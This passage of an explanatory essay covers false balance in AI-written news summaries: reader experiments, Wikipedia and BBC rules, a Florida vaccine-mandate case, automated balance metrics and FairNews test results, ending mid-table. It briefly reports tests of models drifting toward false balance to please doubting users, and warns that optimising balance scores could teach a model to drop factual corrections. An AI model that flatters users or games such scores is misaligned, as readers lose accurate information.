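The extra supporters did not reliably protect people's attitudes to the vaccine or their intention to get it, even in the third experiment, where all the guests spoke. The researchers kept the total number of arguments the same, so five supporters shared the material that three presented in the other version. A summary with five articles from one side would probably also contain more arguments, which might work better. But the result doesn't support the idea that readers will infer the state of the evidence from the number of sources.

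Answering the opponent's claims worked much better than warning people about false balance. In the third experiment, whether the supporters replied accounted for about 13% of the variation in how far people's intentions changed, once other factors were set aside. A written warning before the programme accounted for about 2%.

Later evidence on warnings is less encouraging. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (Han, Snook and Day, 2026), 307 people read that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Three comments from each side still made them perceive less agreement among the experts, and a warning about fake debates had minimal effect. Schmid and colleagues asked about people's own intentions instead, but a general warning at the top of a summary still looks like a poor substitute for a direct reply. If a contrarian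 claims that a vaccine's ingredients are toxic, the next sentence should give the dose and what safety studies found at that dose.

### When an AI writes the account

The experiments above used comments and articles written by people. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) used material closer to an AI news summary. About 2,000 people saw a mock search page, most with an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. The summaries influenced their attitudes, but none presented both sides, so the experiment doesn't measure false balance. A better test would use three versions of one AI news summary: one with only the well-supported position, one with both positions, and one with both plus a weight-of-evidence statement. Readers would then estimate how much experts agree.

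A model might also introduce false balance itself, to please a user who doubts the science. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models. None of the models moved towards false balance when the user expressed doubt. Llama-3.1-8B instead used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate change, but its corrections of common vaccine myths became slightly weaker.

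Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama became less firm when stating established facts but firmer when correcting myths. A developer who tests only one message at a time would miss this. The models tested were small and old, and they answered without a set of news articles, so the results are weak evidence of how a current system would handle conflicting sources.

In a news system, the developer's instructions may be a greater risk than the user's doubts. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) proposes to remedy search results that favour one side, partly by telling the model not to accept a document's conclusion just because the document is long or forceful, and to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. The advice about length and tone is good. But search results can favour one side because the evidence does, and then telling the model to weigh both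 sides equally could produce false balance. "Weigh each claim by the quality of its evidence" would be a safer instruction.

Another option is to balance only certain questions. *MODS* (2025) describes a system that summarises the "yes" and "no" answers to debatable questions. The paper limits the system to questions with equally valid opposing perspectives, and gives "Is the earth flat?" as an example of one it should not balance. This works when people choose the questions in advance, but a news system must cover whatever happens that day, and a single story can contain both kinds of question.

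### Due weight and due impartiality

Some large publishers have rules against automatically treating all sides equally. Under Wikipedia's rule, called due weight, articles should represent every significant viewpoint in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources rather than among the general public. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no space in a general article, so Wikipedia's article on the Earth does not discuss modern belief in a flat Earth.

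Due weight resembles giving each position places in proportion to its coverage, but the result depends heavily on which sources are counted. On scientific subjects, Wikipedia's editors prefer textbooks and reviews of research to news reports. A news system that applied the same formula to its candidate articles would measure how much newsrooms had written about each position. In the 1990s, that would have reproduced the split that Boykoff and Boykoff found.

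The BBC requires "due impartiality", which means impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the programme, given its subject and what the audience is likely to expect. Programmes don't have to give every view equal time or give a minority view the same weight as an established consensus. The rule also applies to disputes about values, where "due" usually means including a wide range of opinion over a suitable period.

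The BBC has had trouble following this rule on science. After a 2011 review criticised some of its coverage, it began offering workshops on false balance, and in 2014 its governing body told programmes to find out which view most scientists support and to tell audiences plainly. In 2017, the former chancellor Nigel Lawson said on BBC radio that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade. This was false, and the presenter did not challenge it. Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, ruled in 2018 that the programme had broken its accuracy rules. The BBC could have interviewed Lawson without breaking those rules if the presenter had corrected him.

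*A dangerous balancing act* offers a simpler version of both rules for an AI summary. It quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger, who recommended "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". This is difficult to apply because someone must first assess the evidence.

### Who decides what is settled

Journalists seldom have the expertise to judge a scientific dispute. *Weight of Evidence Reporting* quotes the communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody, who wrote that they are "rarely in a position to determine what's true" and use balance as a substitute. She proposed that reporters find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell their audience. That is easier than judging who is right, but reporters still have to decide who counts as an expert and establish exactly what the experts agree on.

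*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models lack the experience that expert judgement depends on, but that people treat them as experts because they are fluent. This objection is strongest when a model decides a scientific question for itself, and weaker when it reports what a named review concluded, because readers can check the review.

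Experts' public statements can mislead, as the reporting of COVID-19's origin showed. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in the medical journal The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The letter's organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the suspicions, but the signatories declared no competing interests. That month, the Washington Post described a senator's suggestion that the virus might have come from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory that experts had debunked. In February 2021, Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made.

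By the end of May 2021, the Post had corrected its article, Facebook had lifted its ban, and 18 scientists had written in the journal Science that an accidental laboratory release and a natural jump from animals were both still viable explanations.

The experts who favoured a natural origin may well have been right. In a survey published in 2024, 168 specialists gave it an average probability of 77%. In June 2025, advisers to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that they couldn't rule out a laboratory accident without information China had not provided. The CIA had favoured a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence. The mistake in 2020 was to treat a probable answer as settled. Some coverage also confused the claim that someone had engineered the virus with the claim that a natural virus had escaped by accident, although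 evidence against the first does little to rule out the second.

A weight-of-evidence statement that named its source could have avoided much of this. In February 2020, an honest one would have read: "In a letter to The Lancet, 27 scientists said the virus had a natural origin. No investigation has established where it came from." In 2024, it could have cited the 77% figure. Neither would have justified leaving out the laboratory explanation.

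A developer can require the model to find an assessment of the exact claim in the story before it describes the question as settled. This could be a systematic review, a survey of specialists or a report by a scientific body. A signed letter should not be enough. Cook and colleagues give the example of the Leipzig Declaration, a 1995 document disputing the climate consensus. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied signing it.

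A single official body isn't enough to establish which side the evidence favours. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. Large studies from several countries had found no link, and the new page was not based on comparable new research. A model that relied only on the agency would have started treating a well-studied question as open. The model should look for agreement among independent institutions, preferably in different countries, and check whether any change of position followed new evidence.

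These requirements will sometimes make a summary too cautious. In the first days of an outbreak there may be no review or survey, even if nearly every specialist already agrees. The system can then name the specialists and report what they think. Excess caution is a smaller error than declaring the matter closed, and the system can correct it when an assessment appears.

### When the dispute is about values

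A summary that leaves out a side can lose the trust of people who hold that view. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers about 20 disputed policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was 0.47 among conservatives for answers that argued only the liberal case, and 0.48 among liberals for answers that argued only the conservative case. Answers with a short paragraph from each side averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals.

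People's approval of an answer that argued only their own side's case was about 0.75, and it fell only slightly when the answer included both sides. The drop was larger on some subjects, especially abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%.

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values. They asked whether people favoured carbon taxes, for instance, rather than whether the climate was changing. The results are a good reason to include both sides when values divide them, but they don't show that readers would trust a summary more if it gave equal space to a false claim.

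Some participants complained that the balanced answers created false balance. One wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools. Such complaints don't reliably show which questions are settled, because people can be as certain about a value as about a fact. A developer who removed a side whenever enough readers called it illegitimate would soon exclude ordinary political opinions.

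Some questions that sound factual also depend on values. Whether a vaccine is safe, for example, depends partly on how much risk a person accepts. A summary can avoid some of this by stating the risk, such as one serious allergic reaction in about a million doses, instead of using words like "safe". People also argue about facts when they disagree about values, because "the vaccine doesn't work" can seem a stronger objection than "the government shouldn't make me take it". A summary that only corrects the factual claim leaves out the objection that many of them actually care about.

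### Florida's vaccine mandates, question by question

The Florida story raises several kinds of question. Treating it as one dispute between supporters and opponents of mandates would either give false claims about vaccines too much room or give a serious argument about parents' rights too little. The table separates the questions for the four vaccines that the health department can stop requiring on its own, including those against chickenpox and hepatitis B.

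| Question | What could answer it | How to treat the sides | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the vaccines work? | Trials and disease records | State the answer and correct false claims | "All four vaccines greatly reduce the risk of serious illness." |
| What would happen without the requirements? | Vaccination rates after similar changes | Give the best estimate and its uncertainty | "Fewer children would probably get the vaccines, but the size of the drop is uncertain." |
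| May the state legally require them? | Court rulings and statutes | Report the law and any live challenge | "The US Supreme Court upheld school vaccine requirements in 1922." |
| Should the state require them? | No evidence alone | Give each side's reasons comparable space | "Supporters of the change say parents should decide. Opponents say schools should protect children from preventable diseases." |

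The evidence that childhood vaccines work is lopsided enough that the summary should simply state it. For example, invasive cases of *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), which can cause meningitis, have fallen by more than 99% among young American children since Hib vaccines were introduced. If an official or campaigner says that the vaccines don't work, the summary can report the claim when it is part of the news, with the correction in the same sentence or the next one. The AI shouldn't search for a doctor who agrees just to have someone represent that side. The summary should cover safety in a separate sentence, with the known side effects and how often they occur, because a vaccine can work well and still have risks that parents want to know about.

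The summary should be less certain about what ending Florida's vaccine mandates would do, because that is a prediction. After California stopped allowing exemptions for personal beliefs in 2016, the share of kindergarten pupils with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6% in a year. Stricter rules therefore seem to raise vaccination, although California also tightened its checks on pupils who had started school without all their vaccines. Florida would be loosening its rules, and many parents would still vaccinate out of habit or on a doctor's advice, so vaccination could fall by more or less than it rose in California.

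The prediction also has to match the vaccines in the story. News reports about mandates often discuss measles, but ending the measles requirement would take a vote of the legislature. If that happened, a simple formula would help to show what was at stake:

coverage needed = (1 − 1 ÷ people infected by one case) ÷ vaccine effectiveness

In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 15 others, and two doses of the vaccine are about 97% effective. The coverage needed to stop sustained spread is therefore (1 − 1/15) ÷ 0.97, or about 96%. Florida's kindergarten coverage was already about 89% in the 2024–25 school year. The formula assumes that people mix evenly, but unvaccinated children often attend the same schools, so some places face a higher risk than the state average suggests. A summary could say that dropping the measles vaccine requirement would probably make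 outbreaks more likely. It shouldn't blame every later outbreak on the change, because coverage was already too low with the requirement in place.

If a forecaster disagrees, the summary should include the reason. An economist might expect little change because most parents already want the vaccines, and readers can check that reason against later figures. If the forecaster's reason is that the diseases are harmless, the summary should correct that false claim.

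Whether the state may compel vaccination is both a legal and a moral question. The legal answer starts with *Zucht v. King*, the 1922 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a school vaccine requirement in San Antonio, Texas. A summary should report a current lawsuit if there is one, but it doesn't need to divide its space equally between the ruling and its critics.

Both sides of the moral question deserve equal treatment. Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, told CNN in September 2025 that his department had not projected how many more cases the change would cause, because he considered it a matter of parents' rights. Critics could reasonably object that people need a projection to judge the policy. But evidence that vaccines work doesn't answer Ladapo's argument, since someone can accept that evidence and still think the state should not compel parents. An article claiming that vaccines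 are useless would represent this side poorly, even if it came from a popular outlet.

The AI should also present the strongest case for keeping the mandates. Some children can't have certain vaccines for medical reasons and depend on the people around them being immune. A parent's decision can therefore affect another family's child, which is why many people who value personal freedom still accept the mandates.

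This argument is stronger for some vaccines than for others. Chickenpox spreads easily in a classroom, while hepatitis B spreads mainly through blood and other body fluids. Someone who accepts mandates only to protect other people might want to keep the chickenpox requirement and drop the one for hepatitis B. A summary with one side for the mandates and one against would leave out that position, so it should tell readers how each disease spreads before setting out the arguments.

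## How the balance of a summary is measured

A company that publishes thousands of AI summaries a day can't have people check them all for balance, so researchers have devised measures that software can calculate. Some count a summary's sentences by political leaning, some score its wording, and others check which of the people or arguments in the sources appear in the summary.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) combined five such measures in *When Bigger Isn't Better* and applied them to summaries of FairNews, a dataset of 742 articles about 181 events. Each event has at least one article each from the left, centre and right.

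### Counting sentences by lean

Suppose an AI writes a ten-sentence summary in which five sentences lean left, two lean to the centre and three lean right. Huang and colleagues have a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, label each sentence. They then calculate:

gap = share of the most common lean − share of the least common lean

Here the gap is 50% − 20% = 30 percentage points, and zero would be a perfect score. The gap doesn't show which lean has more sentences, since three left and five right sentences would also give 30 points. A fair account of a dispute with no centre position can also score badly. Five sentences from the left and five from the right give a gap of 50 points, because the centre has none.

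Another of the five measures compares the summary with its sources. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one mix into the other. Left sits at −1, centre at 0 and right at 1, an arrangement that fits the figures in the paper's worked examples. Moving a tenth of the mix from left to centre costs 0.10, and moving it from left to right costs 0.20. With three leans in these positions, the total is always:

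distance = |sources' left share − summary's left share| + |sources' right share − summary's right share|

The bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. If four of the six source articles are from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, the distance is 0.167 + 0.133 = 0.30. With two from each, it is 0.167 + 0.033 = 0.20. The table also includes a summary that copies the 4/1/1 mix and one that divides its sentences equally.

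| Summary's mix (left / centre / right) | Gap | Distance from 4/1/1 sources | Distance from 2/2/2 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 67% / 17% / 17% | 50 points | 0 | 0.50 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0 |

The measures disagree because the gap compares a summary with three equal shares, while the distance compares it with the sources the system retrieved. When those sources are 4/1/1, no summary can score perfectly on both, and a small distance means only that the summary kept the imbalance. The ten-sentence summary is further right than the 4/1/1 sources but further left than the 2/2/2 ones, so even the direction of the error can change. A developer therefore has to choose between equal and proportional allocation before choosing a measure.

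Huang and colleagues calculate FairNews's distances differently. They run the classifier once on the whole summary and treat its confidence in each label as that label's share of the summary. But confidence doesn't measure how much of the content leans each way, because a few telling phrases can make a classifier almost certain that a text leans left. If it were 90% confident that the ten-sentence summary leans left, 4% that it is centrist and 6% that it leans right, the distance from the 2/2/2 sources would be 0.84 instead of 0.20.

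The paper's charts are also easy to misread, because the researchers rescaled each measure so that the best result in their tests became 1 and the worst became 0. For the gap, a score of 1 corresponds to about 47 points, which is still far from equal.

### Scoring the wording

The simplest measure of wording is the share of neutral sentences:

neutral share = neutral sentences ÷ all sentences

Huang and colleagues use NewsSentiment, a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral towards a person or other target. A higher share of neutral sentences is better, but accurate reporting can lower it. "Public health experts criticised the plan" might count as negative towards the plan, although it only reports what the experts did.

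A model can also raise its score by softening what people said. In one FairNews example, Rudy Giuliani, then Donald Trump's lawyer, objected to the jailing of Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman. He said jail was for people who try to kill witnesses, not for people who just talk to them. The summary reported that he thought Manafort's actions weren't severe enough for prison. The neutral share was 38% in the sources and 44% in the summary, but readers of the summary would not learn how heated Giuliani had been.

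Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, measured emotional wording relative to a neutral account of the same event. They used a dictionary that rates words for valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). For each summary, their software:

1. removes every word that also appears in the neutral account;
2. keeps the remaining words with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35;
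3. adds up the arousal scores of those words.

Suppose a summary of a bombing contains "attack", "slaughter" and "heroic". "Attack" adds nothing to the score because the neutral account also uses it, so the summary isn't penalised for covering a grim event. If "slaughter" has an arousal of 0.9 and "heroic" 0.6, the summary scores 1.5, where lower is better.

The neutral accounts came from AllSides' roundups, so the score depends partly on the vocabulary of AllSides editors. A breaking story may not have a roundup yet. Longer summaries tend to score worse because the software adds the scores instead of averaging them. A dictionary scores "dangerous" the same way even in "not dangerous", and a summary that uses calm language but leaves out one side's case can score zero.

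To test the measure, Lee and colleagues asked people which of two summaries was more biased. The measure matched their answers in 80% of 50 comparisons, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The judges were all non-Americans who considered themselves unbiased about American parties. This reduced the risk of partisan answers, but such readers may miss loaded terms that an American would notice, such as "pro-life" or "death tax".

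### Checking who appears, and in what light

FairNews's fourth measure checks how many of the people, organisations and places named in the sources also appear in the summary:

entity coverage = named entities the summary keeps ÷ named entities in the sources

Software finds the names and ignores dates and numbers. In another example about the Manafort case, the sources named 74 entities and the summary kept eight, a coverage of 10.8%. The summary dropped every Democratic critic, but eight names drawn evenly from both parties would have given the same score. A summary could also raise its coverage by listing names without giving anyone's argument, and the measure leaves out people whom the sources don't name. A developer would learn more by calculating coverage separately for the people each side relies on.

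The fifth measure compares how the sources and the summary treat the entities mentioned most often. For each entity, the classifier finds the shares of negative, neutral and positive sentences, and the software calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of shares. In the same example, 5% of the source sentences about Robert Mueller, the special counsel, were negative, compared with 67% in the summary. The rest were neutral, so the distance is 0.62. A distance of zero would mean that the shares were the same in the summary as in the sources.

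Preserving how the sources treat someone can conflict with neutral wording. If half the sources' sentences about a senator are insults, a summary needs the same proportion of negative sentences about the senator to score zero. The classifier may also confuse what people say with what others say about them. The paper lists "Giuliani criticises the judge's decision" among negative contexts for Giuliani, although the sentence says nothing against him. To save processing time, Huang and colleagues check only two entities per event, so a summary could treat everyone else unfairly without affecting its score.

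### Tracing statements back to the articles

Giving each sentence a single lean ignores facts that outlets of every lean report. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* instead credits a statement to every article that supports it. A language model first splits the summary into simple statements and removes repeats. A second model then estimates the probability that each article supports each statement. The average of these probabilities is the article's coverage, and the summary's score is:

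Equal Coverage = average over the leans of |coverage of all articles − coverage of that lean's articles|

Suppose the ten-sentence summary has two sources from each lean. Each left article supports six of the ten sentences, each centre article five and each right article four. Overall coverage is 0.5, so the score is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.07, where zero is perfect. That looks much better than a gap of 30 points, because facts that articles share count towards the coverage of each one.

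The same feature creates the measure's biggest weakness. A summary containing only facts that all six articles report gets a perfect score, because each lean has the same coverage, even though it leaves out the whole disagreement. The measure also counts quoting an opponent as coverage. If a left-leaning outlet quotes the surgeon general's case for ending Florida's mandates in order to rebut it, that statement counts as covered by the left.

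The researchers asked people to judge 25 summaries for which Equal Coverage and a proportional measure gave different results, and the judgements matched Equal Coverage better in 17. These were summaries of product reviews, which the researchers chose because reviews are short and because untrained people find it easier to tell positive from negative than left from right. The test therefore offers limited support for using Equal Coverage on political news.

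A related measure, Coverage Parity, looks for habits across many summaries:

Coverage Parity = average over the leans of |average of (article's coverage − overall coverage for its story)|

The inner average keeps plus and minus signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose one system covers the left's articles better than the right's in every story. Another favours the left in half its stories and the right by the same amount in the other half. Their average Equal Coverage could be identical, but the second system would have a perfect Coverage Parity of zero. Coverage Parity is therefore useful for finding a system's overall tendency, but it would hide the bias of a system that favours the left on immigration and the right on crime.

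The choice of test stories can also skew the results. When summarizing product reviews, nearly all the models gave extra coverage to whichever opinion was most common in the sources. If most stories in a test had mainly left-leaning sources, a model with this habit could appear to favour the left. The researchers avoided this by using equal numbers of source sets dominated by each lean or opinion.

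Question-answering tests start from the points on which the sources disagree. DiverseSumm, the dataset that groups articles by their answers to questions about a story, supports this kind of test. The score is:

answer coverage = different answers in the summary ÷ different answers in the sources

Suppose articles about a data centre give three answers on whether it will create lasting jobs and four on whether the town has enough water. A summary that reports two of the answers on jobs and one on water covers three of seven, or 43%. The test also identifies the missing answers, so the developer knows what to fix. But it can't detect a missing argument that none of the questions covers, and it counts a passing mention the same as a full explanation. A developer should also calculate the score for each side, because a summary can score 43% while leaving out every answer from one side.

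### Comparing a summary with partisan texts

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, had models write three summaries of each article: an ordinary one, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. They then trained classifiers to tell the ordinary summaries from each partisan set, and calculated:

Polarization Index = accuracy on Democratic versus ordinary − accuracy on Republican versus ordinary

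If the accuracies are 60% and 66%, the index is −6 points. The ordinary summaries are harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones, so Vijay and colleagues would describe them as leaning Democratic.

The index depends on how the model portrays each party. If it writes reasonable Democratic summaries and exaggerated Republican ones, a neutral summary will look Democratic. The classifier may also use length to tell the summaries apart. PaLM 2, one of the models tested, averaged 90 words in its ordinary summaries, 98 in its Republican ones and 101 in its Democratic ones.

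Comparing summaries with real coverage avoids the problem of invented partisans. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models summarise centre outlets' reports on 1,018 political events, then compared each summary with a left and a right outlet's article on the same event. It converted each text into a list of numbers and used cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. However, two texts can score as similar because they cover the same details, even if they reach opposite conclusions. For example, a summary that quotes a conservative argument and then refutes it could still resemble the conservative article.

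### Whether the classifier can recognise a lean

The gap and FairNews's version of the distance both depend on a classifier that may be recognising outlets instead of political views. The best evidence comes from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), in which Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets and trained BERT, an early language model, to predict AllSides' left, centre and right labels for them. When the training data included other articles from the same outlets as the test articles, BERT labelled 79.83% of the test articles correctly. When the test outlets were new to it, its accuracy fell to 36.75%, below the 41.67% it would have got by giving every article the most common label.

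Baly and colleagues had removed author and outlet names from the text, but 80% of the time BERT could still identify which of the 73 outlets had published an article. It had apparently learned each outlet's style and the label that went with it.

FairNews uses a version of BERT that almost certainly learned from the same articles. The model's page, Bucket Research's *PoliticalBiasBERT* (2023), describes the training data only as "many examples of politically biased texts", but the one published paper it cites is by Baly and colleagues. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) lists the model as trained on that paper's dataset. The model also got its best F1 score in their tests on that dataset, 57 out of 100. F1 combines the share of articles given a label that deserve it with the share of articles deserving the label that receive it. On three other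 news collections that include all three leans, the model scored 29, 37 and 46, when guessing would give about 33.

FairNews's measurements are partly circular because AllSides' outlet ratings supply the labels for the source articles, and the classifier that labels the summary was also trained on AllSides' labels. If AllSides has put an outlet in the wrong category, the label on its article and the label the classifier gives to text in its style may be wrong in the same direction. The distance could then be small even though both labels are wrong. The classifier also relies on stylistic clues to the outlet, which a model removes if it rewrites every article in its own style.

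Outlet labels are also a weak substitute for labels on individual articles. In the test by Spinde and colleagues, an outlet's rating poorly predicted how readers saw a single article. In the dataset of Baly and colleagues, only 3.11% of articles have a different label from their outlet, which Volf and Simko consider an acceptable error. But many of those article labels may repeat the outlet's, because the labelling methods that both of these papers describe, such as blind surveys, are the ones AllSides uses to rate outlets.

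Single sentences are harder still, because the classifier has to label each one left, centre or right. "The committee votes on Tuesday" has no lean, and "Both parties blamed the governor" may have two. If a classifier labelled ten sentences at random, the gap would average about 31 points, and 63% of summaries would have a gap of at least 30. So a developer could learn almost nothing from the gap in the example if the classifier's labels were close to random. Averaging over many summaries doesn't solve this, because gaps are never negative and so can't cancel out. A developer should compare the average with the gap that random labels would produce.

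Baly and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on new outlets from 36.75% to 51.41% by training it to treat articles with the same lean from different outlets as similar, and articles with different leans from the same outlet as different. Volf and Simko trained a larger classifier on many kinds of political text, and it scored between 42 and 64 on the news collections that included all three leans and were held out of training.

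A language model can also rate a summary's balance. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used one to place articles and their summaries on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and to judge whether each text was positive, neutral or negative towards Democrats and, separately, towards Republicans. Separate scores are useful because an article can criticise both parties. But a language model may have learned outlets' ratings from the web, so the developer should remove outlet names and have people label a sample of the same text as a check.

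### Asking readers of different politics

People can judge things that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether a summary makes one side's reasons sound foolish. The simplest approach is to have people on each side rate the summary and report the groups' averages separately. In the study by Stray and colleagues, answers that argued only one side's case got an average approval of about 0.75 from that side and less than 0.5 from the other. The overall average of roughly 0.6 would hide the difference. A developer could instead use the lower of the two averages as the score:

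shared approval = the lower of the two sides' average ratings

By this measure, the one-sided answers score below 0.5, and the answers with a paragraph from each side score 0.68.

Someone who hasn't read the source articles may approve of a fluent summary without realizing that it left out their side's best argument. Raters should therefore see the articles, or at least a list of each side's main points, before they score the summary. Reading six articles for every summary takes a lot of time, so this method works better as a monthly check on a sample of summaries than as a test of every summary a system publishes.

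Readers often disagree about bias, so the number of raters matters as well. In the product-review test of Equal Coverage, three people judged each summary and agreed only moderately, even though product reviews are a much simpler subject than politics. Political summaries probably need dozens of readers from each side, including people who don't follow their party's line on the issue. The summaries should also leave out outlet names, or readers may rate the outlets instead of the text.

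### A good score for a false claim

None of these measures checks a claim against outside evidence. Suppose an AI has two articles from outlets of each political lean about a public meeting on vaccines. Outlets on one side quote doctors who say that vaccines don't cause autism, outlets on the other quote campaigners who say that they do, and the centre outlets describe the argument. The AI writes three calm sentences from each pair of articles and names everyone who spoke.

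If the classifiers work as intended, the gap is zero, the distance from the sources is zero, and every sentence is neutral. Entity coverage is 100%, and so is answer coverage, because the summary includes both the true answer and the false one. The summary would even pass the accuracy test that Xia and colleagues used, which checks whether the source article supports each sentence, because the campaigners did say what the summary reports.

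Correcting the false claim could make the scores worse. Suppose the AI adds the sentence "Large studies in several countries have found no link." If the classifier gives this sentence the same lean as the doctors' side, the mix becomes 4/3/3. The gap rises to 10 points and the distance from the sources to 0.10. If the studies don't appear in the articles, the accuracy test would also count the sentence as "unverifiable". Training a model to do well on these scores could teach it to leave the correction out.

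The evidence needs its own check. A person or a model can list the summary's factual claims, compare each one with systematic reviews or other independent assessments, and calculate:

correction rate = false claims corrected in the same or next sentence ÷ false claims repeated

The invented summary has a correction rate of zero without the added sentence and 100% with it. The developer can then leave corrections out of the count of sentences by lean, so the model doesn't lose marks for including them.

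## What tests of AI summaries have found

A model that reads equal numbers of articles from the left, centre and right doesn't reliably write a balanced summary. In the FairNews test, Huang and colleagues gave 13 language models evenly divided sets of articles and used a classifier to estimate the political mix of the summaries. Averaged over the models, the mix was 37.5% left, 10.8% centre and 51.7% right.

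The models come from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which anyone can download. None of them is among the most capable models now available. A developer can learn from the results which faults to look for, but not how often a newer model would have them.

### Evenly divided sources

Huang and colleagues built FairNews from All the News 2.0, a collection of 2.7 million articles and essays from 27 American publications. Software grouped articles into events if they appeared within three days of each other and shared enough distinctive words. The researchers labelled each article with its outlet's AllSides rating, merging Lean Left with Left and Lean Right with Right. They kept only events that outlets of all three leans had covered, and left out sport, entertainment and any event whose articles totalled 5,000 words or more. One researcher also checked 30 events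 by hand.

Events have 4.1 articles on average, and the larger ones contain more from the left. To test balance, the researchers used only events with the same number of articles from each lean. Every event with three articles qualifies, so they used at least 75 events.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1) | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 30.3% | 7.2% | 62.5% |
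| Gemma 3 (12) | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 (1) | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 (3) | 37.4% | 6.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 (70) | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 45.6% | 5.5% | 48.9% |
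| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

All 13 models gave the centre much less than a third, and ten gave the right more than the left. Huang and colleagues suggest that the shortage of centre content may come from the models' training text or from summarizing itself.

The classifier, which did poorly in other researchers' tests, could also be responsible. If it seldom labels any text as centre, the centre will look under-represented in every summary. The researchers could check this by running the classifier on the source articles, but they used the outlets' ratings to determine the sources' political mix.

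Some of the lean to the right may reflect the news of the period, because Donald Trump was president for most of the years the collection covers and many of the people making news were Republicans. In one example, about the jailing of Trump's former campaign chairman, the sources were evenly divided but the summary was 15% left, 20% centre and 65% right. It focused on Trump's complaints of unfair treatment and on the defence of the president's power to pardon by his lawyer, Rudy Giuliani. It only briefly mentioned a bill by Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman, to deter such pardons. Schiff's case deserved more room, but reporting what Giuliani said isn't biased simply because he was a Republican.

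Huang and colleagues also compared the events with evenly divided sources with the full set of 181. When the sources were evenly divided, the summaries kept a larger share of the people and organisations named in the articles, and most models came closer to the sources' political mix. But in most models the gap between the most and least common leans was wider, and the treatment of prominent people differed more from that in the sources. The share of neutral sentences hardly changed.

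The improvement in names may reflect the number of articles more than balance. Most of the evenly divided events have only three articles, so they contain fewer names and a summary can more easily include most of them. Comparing events with the same number of articles would separate the two explanations.

### An earlier study that found a lean to the left

In 2024, Vijay and colleagues found a lean in the opposite direction. They used Google News to collect 20,344 articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2) wrote ordinary, Democratic and Republican summaries of each article, about 244,000 in all.

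The Polarization Index was negative, indicating a Democratic lean, in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic, and it averaged −2.83 percentage points. The largest lean was PaLM 2's on guns, at −9.49 points. Vicuna-7B leaned slightly towards Republicans on guns and healthcare, and its average was practically zero (−0.04).

The lean was usually small. On average, a classifier could tell ordinary summaries from Democratic ones 55.45% of the time and from Republican ones 57.99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the ordinary summaries must therefore have looked much like both partisan versions.

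Some of the lean may also have come from the articles, which Vijay and colleagues chose by topic without balancing the outlets. If Google News returned more left-leaning articles, faithful summaries would resemble the Democratic versions more often, even if the models added no slant.

Huang and colleagues describe their results as consistent with this study because both found that summaries weren't neutral. But the summaries leaned in different directions, and the studies used different models, articles and ways of measuring lean. The two studies therefore give no basis for saying that AI summaries in general favour the left or the right. A developer has to test the specific system, using a score that shows both the direction and size of any lean.

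### Model size and the order of articles

A larger model isn't necessarily fairer. The table compares the largest model in each FairNews family with a medium-sized one, using all 181 events. Lower is better for the gap, the distance and the change in treatment.

| Model | Gap between leans | Distance from sources' mix | Neutral sentences | Named entities kept | Change in treatment of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
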